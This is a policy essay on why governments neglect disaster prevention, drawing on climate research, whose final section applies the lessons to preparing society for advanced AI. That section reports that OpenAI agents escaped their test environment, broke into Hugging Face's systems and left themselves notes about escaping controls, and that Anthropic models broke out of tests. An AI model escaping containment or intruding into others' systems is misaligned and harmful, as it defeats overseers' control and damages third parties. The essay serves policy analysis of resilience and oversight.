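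Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. Voters also approved nine of eleven state referendums on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022, about the same success rate as other referendums.

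Both findings can be true. People can read on a survey or ballot paper what the money is for, whereas few voters in the counties Healy and Malhotra studied would have known that a flood-control grant had arrived. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters hear even less about it. In one of Healy and Malhotra's tests, the largest projects earned no more votes than small ones, which counts against this explanation, but the study had no data on news coverage.

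Later studies suggest that voters can reward adaptation when it reaches their own homes. In Mexico City, a programme helped poorer households withstand water shortages. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) reports that neighbourhoods in the programme gave more votes to the party that ran it than similar neighbourhoods outside. California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire, but *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports no overall gain for incumbents. They gained a little where few people had previously lost their insurance, and nothing where such losses were a chronic problem, perhaps because residents there thought the measure came too late or did too little.

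French mayors seeking re-election between 2008 and 2020 did worse after a natural disaster, yet voters did not reward them for prevention plans that protected the town's finances. A hypothetical example shows why prevention can be a poor political choice for a mayor. For £10 million, the mayor can build bigger drains that would cut the damage from a severe flood from £100 million to £40 million. Such a flood has a 1 in 25 chance of happening each year, so the drains would save an average of £96 million over forty years.

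The next election, however, is in four years, and there is an 85 per cent chance that no severe flood will come before then. Suppose the tax rise that pays for the drains loses the mayor one percentage point of the vote. The drains would then help the mayor's re-election only if a flood would lose an unprepared mayor nearly seven points more than a prepared one. A gap that large seems unlikely, because residents of the prepared town would still see £40 million of damage but not the £60 million the drains had prevented. A mayor who had built nothing could also win support by handing out relief.

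### Who pays, and who owns the risk

The invented mayor has a second problem if the national treasury pays for three-quarters of flood repairs. The treasury would then get £72 million of the £96 million that the drains would save, while the town would pay the full cost of building them. The treasury could offer to pay for the drains, but its ministers would then be spending money on works that are unlikely to show a benefit before they leave office.

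Responsibility inside government is just as scattered. Ramsay, the MP who wants a cabinet minister for adaptation, says the health department is responsible for a broken hospital and the education department for a missing school. Drought and heat affect food, housing, transport and energy at once, so adaptation can become "everyone's responsibility and nobody's job". The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes adaptation as a low priority for all seven prime ministers who held office between the Climate Change Act of 2008 and Andy Burnham's arrival. They came from both main parties, which suggests that one party's ideology is not the cause. The cause could still be either how government is organised or a lack of pressure from voters.

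Some international evidence suggests that institutions affect how much cities prepare. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) found that larger cities and those in politically stable countries took more steps to adapt, regardless of how many disasters they had suffered. Costly disasters led to more protection against the same hazard in stable, meritocratic countries, but not elsewhere. These countries are also richer, so it is hard to separate the effects of good government and wealth.

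### How long attention lasts after a disaster

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments change course when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and politicians are willing to act. He called this moment a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly. Thomas Birkland extended the idea to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). His "focusing events" are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at almost the same time as officials. Birkland found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to interest the US Congress in prevention, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for it.

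Some of the best preparations began after disasters. Bangladesh founded its cyclone programme two years after the 1970 storm, and many European governments wrote heat plans after the summer of 2003. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control, including levees in the Central Valley that experts had been warning about for some time. But these examples are all successes, so they don't show how often disasters fail to prompt preparation.

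*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' own ratings of their progress on 22 measures, such as early warning. Countries that suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters between 2007 and 2011 saw their ratings improve no more over the next four years than other countries did. Chile and Japan both had exceptionally severe disasters, but Chile reported large improvements and Japan almost none. Self-ratings are a crude measure, since a bad flood may make officials more honest about their failings. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that disasters by themselves bring reform. Kingdon's theory allows for this, because it holds that a window of opportunity is useless without a proposal and a willing politician, but that also makes the theory hard to test.

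When disasters prompt action, the effect is brief and narrow. In the study of cities, only recent disasters had an effect. Almost half of the 3,604 measures that cities reported were aimed at the kind of hazard that had already struck their region, and cities with more disasters took less action against other kinds. This makes it especially hard to get governments to prepare for something that has never happened, such as several failed harvests at once. Slow changes like sea-level rise rarely provide a focusing event.

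Public interest in flood protection can fade quickly even after a catastrophe, as it did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall, and engineers had made some repairs in between. But the city had been through something similar after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, when the federal government began a levee project that it meant to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still incomplete when Katrina struck.

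Voters' gratitude for disaster relief lasts somewhat longer. Bechtel and Hainmueller estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas, and that about a quarter of this gain remained at the next election, in 2005.

Floods do not reliably create demand for climate policy either. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, which draws on surveys of more than 600,000 people before and after the German floods of July 2021, reports that living through the floods had a negligible effect on concern about climate change and on support for the Greens. That average may hide opposite shifts among different voters. In *Flooding the vote* (2025), which tracked individual voters, exposure made people who had not voted Green before 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do so, but made previous Green voters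 less likely to vote Green again.

Personal experience of disasters also seems to matter less to support for preparedness than knowing what a measure would achieve. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had been through disasters were no more supportive of preparedness spending than those who had not. Patient people were more supportive, as were people who learned that a measure was cheap or effective, regardless of party.

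### Bendell's account of professional denial

In a 2018 paper, Jem Bendell blamed the silence about collapse on the people whose job is to discuss the environment. Drawing on more than twenty years of work with charities, companies and governments, he wrote that none of them had an obvious interest in saying that collapse was likely, because it would put off a charity's members, a company's customers and a party's voters. He made an exception for a few firms that sell supplies to people preparing for collapse.

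It is plausible that people are sometimes discouraged from sharing alarming forecasts. The British prime minister's office reportedly blocked an assessment of ecosystem collapse for being too negative, and the activists whom de Moor interviewed kept their worst fears out of planning meetings. But this is not true in general, because alarming forecasts also attract readers, grants and publicity. French collapsologists have sold many books, and the British actuaries' warning of billions of deaths brought them far more attention than a cautious report would have.

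Organisations would have the same reasons to avoid a forecast of collapse whether it was right or wrong, so Bendell's account also gives no way to distinguish a suppressed truth from an honest disagreement. Researchers could test this by asking climate scientists and officials in an anonymous survey how likely they think collapse is, then comparing the answers with their public statements. Much higher private estimates would support Bendell, while similar estimates would suggest that most experts don't predict collapse because they don't expect it.

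### Security, insurance and economic arguments

Campaigners for government action usually choose less frightening arguments. Chatham House's *Europe’s summer of fires* (2026) urges Britain's new government to treat adaptation as economic policy, and *Adapt to thrive* presents adaptation as a way to achieve the growth and security ministers already want.

These arguments gain more political support partly because somebody in government can act on them. A finance ministry can compare the cost of a reservoir with the cost of a drought. A security council can order ministries to plan for a threat, as Iceland's did with the Atlantic circulation. An insurer can raise the premium on a riverside house, which gives the owner a reason to complain years before the house floods. No ministry is responsible for dealing with a warning that civilisation will collapse, and a minister who accepts the warning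 still has to work out what to do about it.

Economic arguments also require less political agreement. Gilens and colleagues asked about "natural and public health disasters", not climate change, and most Trump voters preferred prevention to come before relief. Bechtel and Mannino also found support across party lines for cheap, effective measures. None of this proves that an economic argument has ever changed a government's decision, because campaigners may be choosing words that suit what ministers already intend to do.

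Each argument has a drawback. Security planners tend to keep their assessments secret, which makes it hard for hospitals and councils to act on them. Insurers protect only people who can pay the premium. Economic arguments favour expensive property, so they would do little for a place like Isle de Jean Charles.

### Unpreparedness and the far right

In Britain, the argument most likely to interest politicians may be that they could lose their seats if the country is unprepared. In *Adapt or die*, written for the centre-left Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), Alvis and Jenkinson (2026) argue that extreme weather makes governments look incompetent and that the populist right exploits the resulting anger. In polling for the report, 81 per cent of voters said Britain is unprepared for the effects of climate change, as did 84 per cent of those who voted for the right-wing party Reform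 UK in 2024. IPPR adds that eight in ten of England's most flood-prone constituencies are on course to elect a Reform MP.

Floods in Spain's Valencia province killed 229 people in October 2024. Jacobin's *Even After Valencia’s Floods, Climate Skeptics Keep Rising* (2025) reports that the conservative regional president resigned a year later over his handling of the emergency, and that support for Vox, a far-right party that plays down climate change, had risen in the meantime. According to New Economy Brief, Vox had cut an emergency response unit in Valencia.

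Far-right parties clearly use extreme weather to promote their cause, but it is much less certain that this wins them many votes. *How far-right parties are using extreme weather events to boost their cause* (Sherlock, 2026) reports that during the heat of 2026 the French politician Jordan Bardella promised to install millions of air conditioners, while a Vox spokesperson blamed wildfires on environmental rules that restrict logging and grazing. The analysts Sherlock interviewed regard immigration and distrust of politics as the main causes of these parties' rise. Flood-prone seats in England may also lean towards Reform for reasons unrelated to flooding, such as the age of their voters. Testing whether flooding affects the vote would require comparing these seats with similar ones that are not at risk.

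IPPR argues that voters are now angrier with a government that did not prepare than with one that responds badly. The Valencia case also only partly supports this argument, because the president lost his job over the response to the flood, not over decades of building on land that floods. If IPPR is right, the hypothetical mayor has more reason to build the drains, but Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that politicians should not count on voters reacting this way.

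Competition with the far right could produce more preparation that voters can see, receive quickly and own, such as air conditioners rather than reservoirs. Air conditioners are much like the relief payments that won votes in America. Byline Times (2025) reported that Reform had pledged to scrap local climate-resilience programmes while running councils in some of England's most flood-exposed areas. Such contradictions do not automatically help green parties. Floods in England have affected how people vote in local elections, but LSE (2025) reports that the Green Party lacked the resources to direct candidates to the places where it might have gained.

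### Why expecting collapse doesn't become a demand for policy

Many people say they expect something terrible. YouGov asked 1,126 American adults about climate change in December 2025. In *Australians are bracing for climate collapse*, Hamilton, an Australian writer on climate politics, describes a national survey he commissioned. The table compares the results of both surveys with those of the 2019 French survey for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès.

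| Country | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2019 | Civilisation as they know it will collapse in the coming years | 65% |
| Australia, 2026 | They are very or extremely concerned about social and economic collapse by 2050 | Nearly a third |
| United States, 2025 | They will see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetime | 47% |
| United States, 2025 | Climate change is likely to cause human extinction | About 25% |
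| United States, 2025 | Climate change will do them a large amount of harm within 50 years | 16% |

The survey questions differed, so these figures do not show that the French are twice as worried as the Australians. The French question covered collapse from any cause, the Australian one measured concern rather than expectation, and a "catastrophic effect" could be a hurricane in another state.

In the same survey, 41 per cent of American respondents thought climate change would do a large amount of harm to the world, but only 21 per cent expected that much harm to their own community. This gap helps to explain why there is so little demand for policy, since people have less reason to press for a flood wall or a grain reserve if they think the disaster will happen to someone else.

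Some of the beliefs may also be weakly held. The share of Republicans who thought climate change was likely to do serious damage to the global economy fell from 48 per cent in May 2025 to 29 per cent in December. Few people revise a considered forecast that quickly. Respondents face no consequences for their survey answers, and some probably use them to show which side they are on.

Others act privately. Nearly a third of the Americans said climate change had made them reconsider where to live, and 15 per cent said the same about having children. Someone who expects the state to fail may see little point in asking it for a plan. Even voters who trust the state can find hardly any party that would prepare for collapse. Most people have also not given up on prevention. Only 9 per cent of Americans think it is too late to avoid the worst effects, and in IPPR's polling 54 per cent of Britons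 wanted adaptation and emissions cuts together, while 5 per cent would prioritise adaptation alone.

### Ranking the explanations

The table runs from the best-supported explanation to the weakest.

| Explanation | Strength of the evidence | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Voters seldom see what prevention achieves | Good: elections, referendums and surveys mostly fit it | Publicise flood works in some towns but not in similar ones, then compare the votes |
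| Those who pay for prevention don't keep the savings, and nobody owns the risk | Fair: the pattern survives changes of government, but few studies isolate it | See whether countries that name risk owners go on to spend more |
| Attention fades before governments act | Mixed: attention does fade, but disasters have little average effect on policy even before it does | Follow proposals that were ready before a disaster and those that were not |
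| Campaigners frame the problem badly | Limited: facts about costs change opinions, with no proof that they change budgets | Give legislators different briefings at random |
| Unpreparedness feeds the far right | Weak: the parties exploit disasters, but may gain little from them | Compare flooded seats with similar dry ones |
| Professionals deny that collapse is likely | Weakest: a few examples, and many people who profit from alarm | Compare experts' private and public estimates |

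Making a minister responsible for flood risk and publicising the benefits of flood defences would reinforce each other. The minister would have a reason to tell voters what the defences had achieved, and voters who knew would have a reason to reward the minister. Publicity is also the cheapest remedy. After a storm tide, for instance, the Environment Agency could send each London household protected by the Thames Barrier a map of how far the water would have come without it.

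## What carries over to preparing for advanced AI

The distinction between mitigation and adaptation has a close counterpart in artificial intelligence (AI). In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of limiting harm. Society can restrict which AI capabilities companies develop and who can use them, which they compare to cutting emissions. Or it can change other things so that a capability does less harm once people have it, which they compare to climate adaptation. They think work on the most advanced systems relies too heavily on restriction.

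### Restricting AI and reducing exposure to it

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of five steps, from developing a capability to the eventual damage. The table applies their chain to a ransomware attack on a hospital, in which criminals lock its computers and demand payment.

| Step | Kind of measure | Hospital example | Climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Restriction | A company trains its model to refuse to write attack code | Building wind farms instead of coal plants |
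| Diffusion | Restriction | The company offers its best hacking tools only to vetted security teams | Capturing carbon dioxide at the chimney |
| Use | Adaptation ("avoidance") | Police forces cooperate to catch attackers, so fewer people try | None, because nobody can deter a storm |
| Initial harm | Adaptation ("defence") | Staff need a second proof of identity to log in | A flood wall |
| Impact | Adaptation ("remedy") | The hospital restores its records from offline backups | Insurance and emergency shelters |

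Suppose criminals attempt 200 such attacks on hospitals a year, a tenth succeed, and each success costs £5 million. The annual loss is £100 million. Restrictions that halved the number of attempts would cut it to £50 million. If hospitals instead cut the success rate to 4 per cent and the loss per successful attack to £2 million, the annual loss would be £16 million. Doing both would reduce it to £8 million. The hospitals' measures matter most if the restrictions fail. If somebody leaked a powerful model and attempts rose to 1,000 a year, unprepared hospitals would lose £500 million and prepared ones £80 million.

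Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to become harder to maintain because AI keeps getting cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and regulators would have to watch thousands of small developers. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that doesn't answer questions about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

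The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, such as licences and export controls, which limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. They think these would be very hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect thousands of products at once. They prefer resilience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they extend the argument from catastrophes to more diffuse harms, because nobody can foresee all of AI's effects.

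There is much less evidence that measures to make society resilient to AI work than that cyclone shelters or heat plans do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts these measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Its examples, such as vaccine stockpiles and offline backups, were developed for older problems, and it finds little research on how well they would work against harms from AI. Known spending on resilience is also small compared with spending on AI itself. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society, while OpenAI and its partners pledged $500 billion over four years for data centres. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but for other causes as well as resilience.

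*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that societies need to be able to survive the emergency response itself, which climate planners rarely have to consider. If a government had to shut down data centres to stop an AI system that nobody could control, it would also cut off the hospitals and banks that relied on them. The government would therefore have more freedom to act if hospitals could run on paper for a week.

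Jem Bendell has not extended his forecast of collapse to AI. In *After the Alarm* (2025), he takes the danger of a superintelligent system seriously but recommends "risk management, rather than alarmism and rejection". He wants AI companies to be liable for harm from their products and to have less power over policy. He also uses AI himself. He doesn't apply his four questions to AI, and nobody else appears to have published a full attempt to do so.

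These four ideas would be easy to apply to AI, even in a town that doesn't believe collapse is coming. The town could ask which services it wants to keep running without AI (resilience), which decisions it should stop handing to machines (relinquishment), which old skills and paper records it should bring back (restoration), and what it owes people who have lost their jobs (reconciliation).

### A shared scenario and a named owner

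A shared warming path, like the one in French law, stops a railway and its power supplier from preparing for different climates. A shared AI scenario would describe what people could do with AI by a certain date. Planners might assume, for example, that by 2028 anyone with £1,000 will be able to rent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to do a week of a skilled hacker's work. Banks, hospitals and power companies could then test their defences against the same threat.

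The main difference is that no agreed model predicts AI capabilities from investment the way climate models predict temperatures from emissions. Contributors to the International AI Safety Report disagree about how quickly capabilities will improve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. They add that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A single official scenario would therefore suggest more agreement than exists. Governments could instead publish two or three and revise them every six months rather than every five years.

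Trigger points may carry over better than reference levels. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow adaptive management from climate policy. It notes that leading AI rules allow for revision but don't specify what kind of information should prompt it. The Thames plan, by contrast, requires engineers to raise some walls once the Barrier closes 50 times a year. An AI rule could similarly require power companies to rebuild their most exposed systems once a publicly available model passes a particular hacking test. The trigger would have to come early enough to leave time for the work, as on the Thames.

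Each AI risk needs a named owner, just as the EU's draft climate law would require for each climate risk. In September 2026, three American bills proposed giving related jobs to three departments, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). One put safety in the Commerce Department, one had the Energy Department test advanced models, and one let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. Even if all three passed, officials could still lose time in an emergency working out who was in charge.

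Responsibility may be easier to assign for an AI incident than for climate damage. The owner of one power station can't be held liable for a particular flood, but a court may be able to establish whose AI agent broke into a computer. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent harm, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that causes can be hard to prove and that the threat of lawsuits could discourage useful development. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) takes a framework for measuring a society's preparedness and extends it to the companies that supply AI agents. But whoever runs a hospital must still be responsible for keeping its backups, because an AI company can't do that for them.

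### The Hugging Face break-in

Climate disasters seldom bring reform unless a proposal is ready and a politician is willing to adopt it. An incident in July 2026 is a test of whether the same is true of AI. OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

American politicians responded quickly. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). By the same day, members of the House had unveiled a "kill switch" bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan,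 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senators from the two parties separately demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). In early September, a Democrat and a Republican proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

The effort then slowed, and by mid-September no bill had enough support, Roll Call reported. President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could regulate themselves. By the end of the month, talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a Senate hearing on AI agents the next day. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, argued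 for liability on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

Congress stayed interested, however. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety and cited the break-in as a reason (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). By 4 December there were three serious bills (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A leading House bill in September would have overridden state AI laws for three years, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

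Measures that existed before July moved faster than the new bills. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release, and a White House body called the SI Force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

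People could also use existing law. In September, a legal campaign group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the case meritless. Liu reports that the group is asking for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and that it is not seeking damages.

This fits the lesson that governments should prepare measures before a crisis, but it is one case with several possible causes. People quoted by Semafor said the Senate talks began largely because a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, as LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken out of tests. The White House might have tightened its reviews even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

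AI incidents can also be harder to notice than floods. Everyone in a flooded town can see the water, but a break-in involving AI may stay secret until the victim or the developer reports it. A company that keeps an incident secret can therefore delay the new rules that publicity would bring. Laws that require companies to report incidents would help. Bernardi and colleagues recommend such laws, as do Narayanan and Kapoor.

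### Measures that suit many futures

Like the coastal town's raisable wall, some AI measures are worth having whichever forecast proves right. Offline backups help a hospital recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack, an ordinary one or a fire. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret", and their examples include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. People with opposite forecasts can support them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor badly underestimate AI, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, since a more dangerous technology makes it even more important to keep improving defences.

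Encryption is a recent example. Cryptographers spent years developing new standards because they feared that future quantum computers would break the old ones. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades in early December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings. Organisations that had already upgraded because of quantum computers now have less to do than those that put it off.

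Some AI defences, unlike sea walls, can also help an attacker. Software that finds flaws for engineers to repair will also find them for criminals, and the International AI Safety Report warns that research meant to strengthen defences could make attacks easier. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem with one group of their own proposals. Releasing open models would spread defensive tools and encourage competition, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course, so they do not count them as "no regret".

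### Inevitability, and the charge of surrender

Warnings about AI can avoid the main weakness of Bendell's message, its claim that collapse is inevitable, by being conditional. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is as bleak as anything in deep adaptation, but the "if" implies that the outcome can be prevented. Bleak expectations also don't necessarily make people passive, and Matthew Billet's survey, which covered AI as well as climate change, suggests the same.

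People who want to build AI quickly also say this is inevitable. Johnson, for example, ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its "edge to China". Competition is an obstacle to slowing down, but some restrictions can still help, as climate treaties among rival countries show. Bendell rejects this kind of fatalism, arguing that commercial pressures are not forces of nature, so people can influence them.

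Critics will probably also call preparing for AI surrender, as Al Gore once did with climate adaptation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models whose weights anyone can download, argues that preparing for the remaining risks "is not a concession to failure" and must reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them. The climate experiments that mostly found no moral hazard offer only limited reassurance about AI, because they didn't cover it and they tested ordinary people, not governments or companies.

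Preparation deserves more suspicion in AI than in climate policy, because some of its advocates want it to replace some restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues count it as a benefit that good adaptation would let companies release models more openly, whereas supporters of sea walls would rarely count extra emissions as a benefit. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends resilience partly because slowing AI down is politically contentious. AI companies that would gain from lighter restrictions also fund some of the preparation. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, set up a $2 million fund for societal resilience.

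The trade can still be reasonable. If hospitals have become hard to attack, society gains little by keeping a useful model from everyone. But the defences have to work before the restrictions are lifted. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company widens access step by step to give society time to prepare. Regulators could make each step depend on tests of the defences, which would give companies a reason to want them finished.

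### Where the comparison misleads

A replacement for the Thames Barrier could take thirty years to build. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly crucial "in the coming months". Hospitals can install backups within months, but replacing all the old software in a country's power stations takes longer, so that work has to begin before there is good evidence that it is needed.

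Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slower change. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". That may be right for the economy as a whole, because companies and schools take years to reorganise around a new tool, but criminals don't have to wait for them. A hospital may need a budget, a contract and staff training before it can defend itself with AI, while an attacker needs only access to a model.

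Attackers also learn, unlike the sea. Criminals look for weak points, and the agents in July found a way out of the environment in which OpenAI was testing them. In the hospital example, if criminals found a way round the new login checks and their success rate rose from 4 to 8 per cent, the prepared hospitals' losses would double from £16 million to £32 million, even though their defences had not changed. Researchers could judge Europe's heat plans on thirty years of deaths because heat does not adapt to the plans. With AI, last year's results are weaker evidence that a defence will work next year, so it needs constant retesting.

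AI is easier to deal with than climate change in other ways. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so governments have far fewer decisions to influence. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, may be a better precedent than climate treaties because relatively few companies made those chemicals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and help for poorer countries. The paper also warns that AI moves faster than climate change and involves more diverse actors. Restrictions are therefore most promising for the newest models, before copies and cheaper rivals spread.

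Unlike carbon dioxide, AI can also help defend against the risks it creates. According to the International AI Safety Report, AI systems can find software flaws, speed up research on treatments and detect outbreaks early. In 2025, a Google agent called Big Sleep reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the best models are usually more capable than the widely available ones, so defenders who get early access could repair flaws before attackers can find them. This advantage lasts only as long as the gap between the models, and it only helps organisations that install the repairs.

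The comparison is weakest for AI systems much more capable than people. A column in Independent Australia argues that the causes of climate change are known and possible remedies exist, but that neither is true of artificial superintelligence. Preparation could also reach a hard limit, as adaptation has for coral reefs. Bernardi and colleagues suggest disempowering harmful AI decision-makers as one remedy for loss of control, but this works only while people still have the power to do it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* cites recent work suggesting that rigorous security engineering could minimise the threat even from a superintelligent system, though nobody can test this on such a system until one exists.

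Climate planners also have less choice than AI planners about what to prepare for. Carbon dioxide already in the air will keep the planet warm for centuries, so countries need to adapt even if emissions stop. Similarly, developers can't recall every copy of an AI model that people have already downloaded. But a company can withhold a model that exists only on its own computers, or decide not to build the next one. The climate comparison is therefore a good guide to preparing for capabilities that have already spread, but governments still have to decide whether to allow systems that nobody has built.
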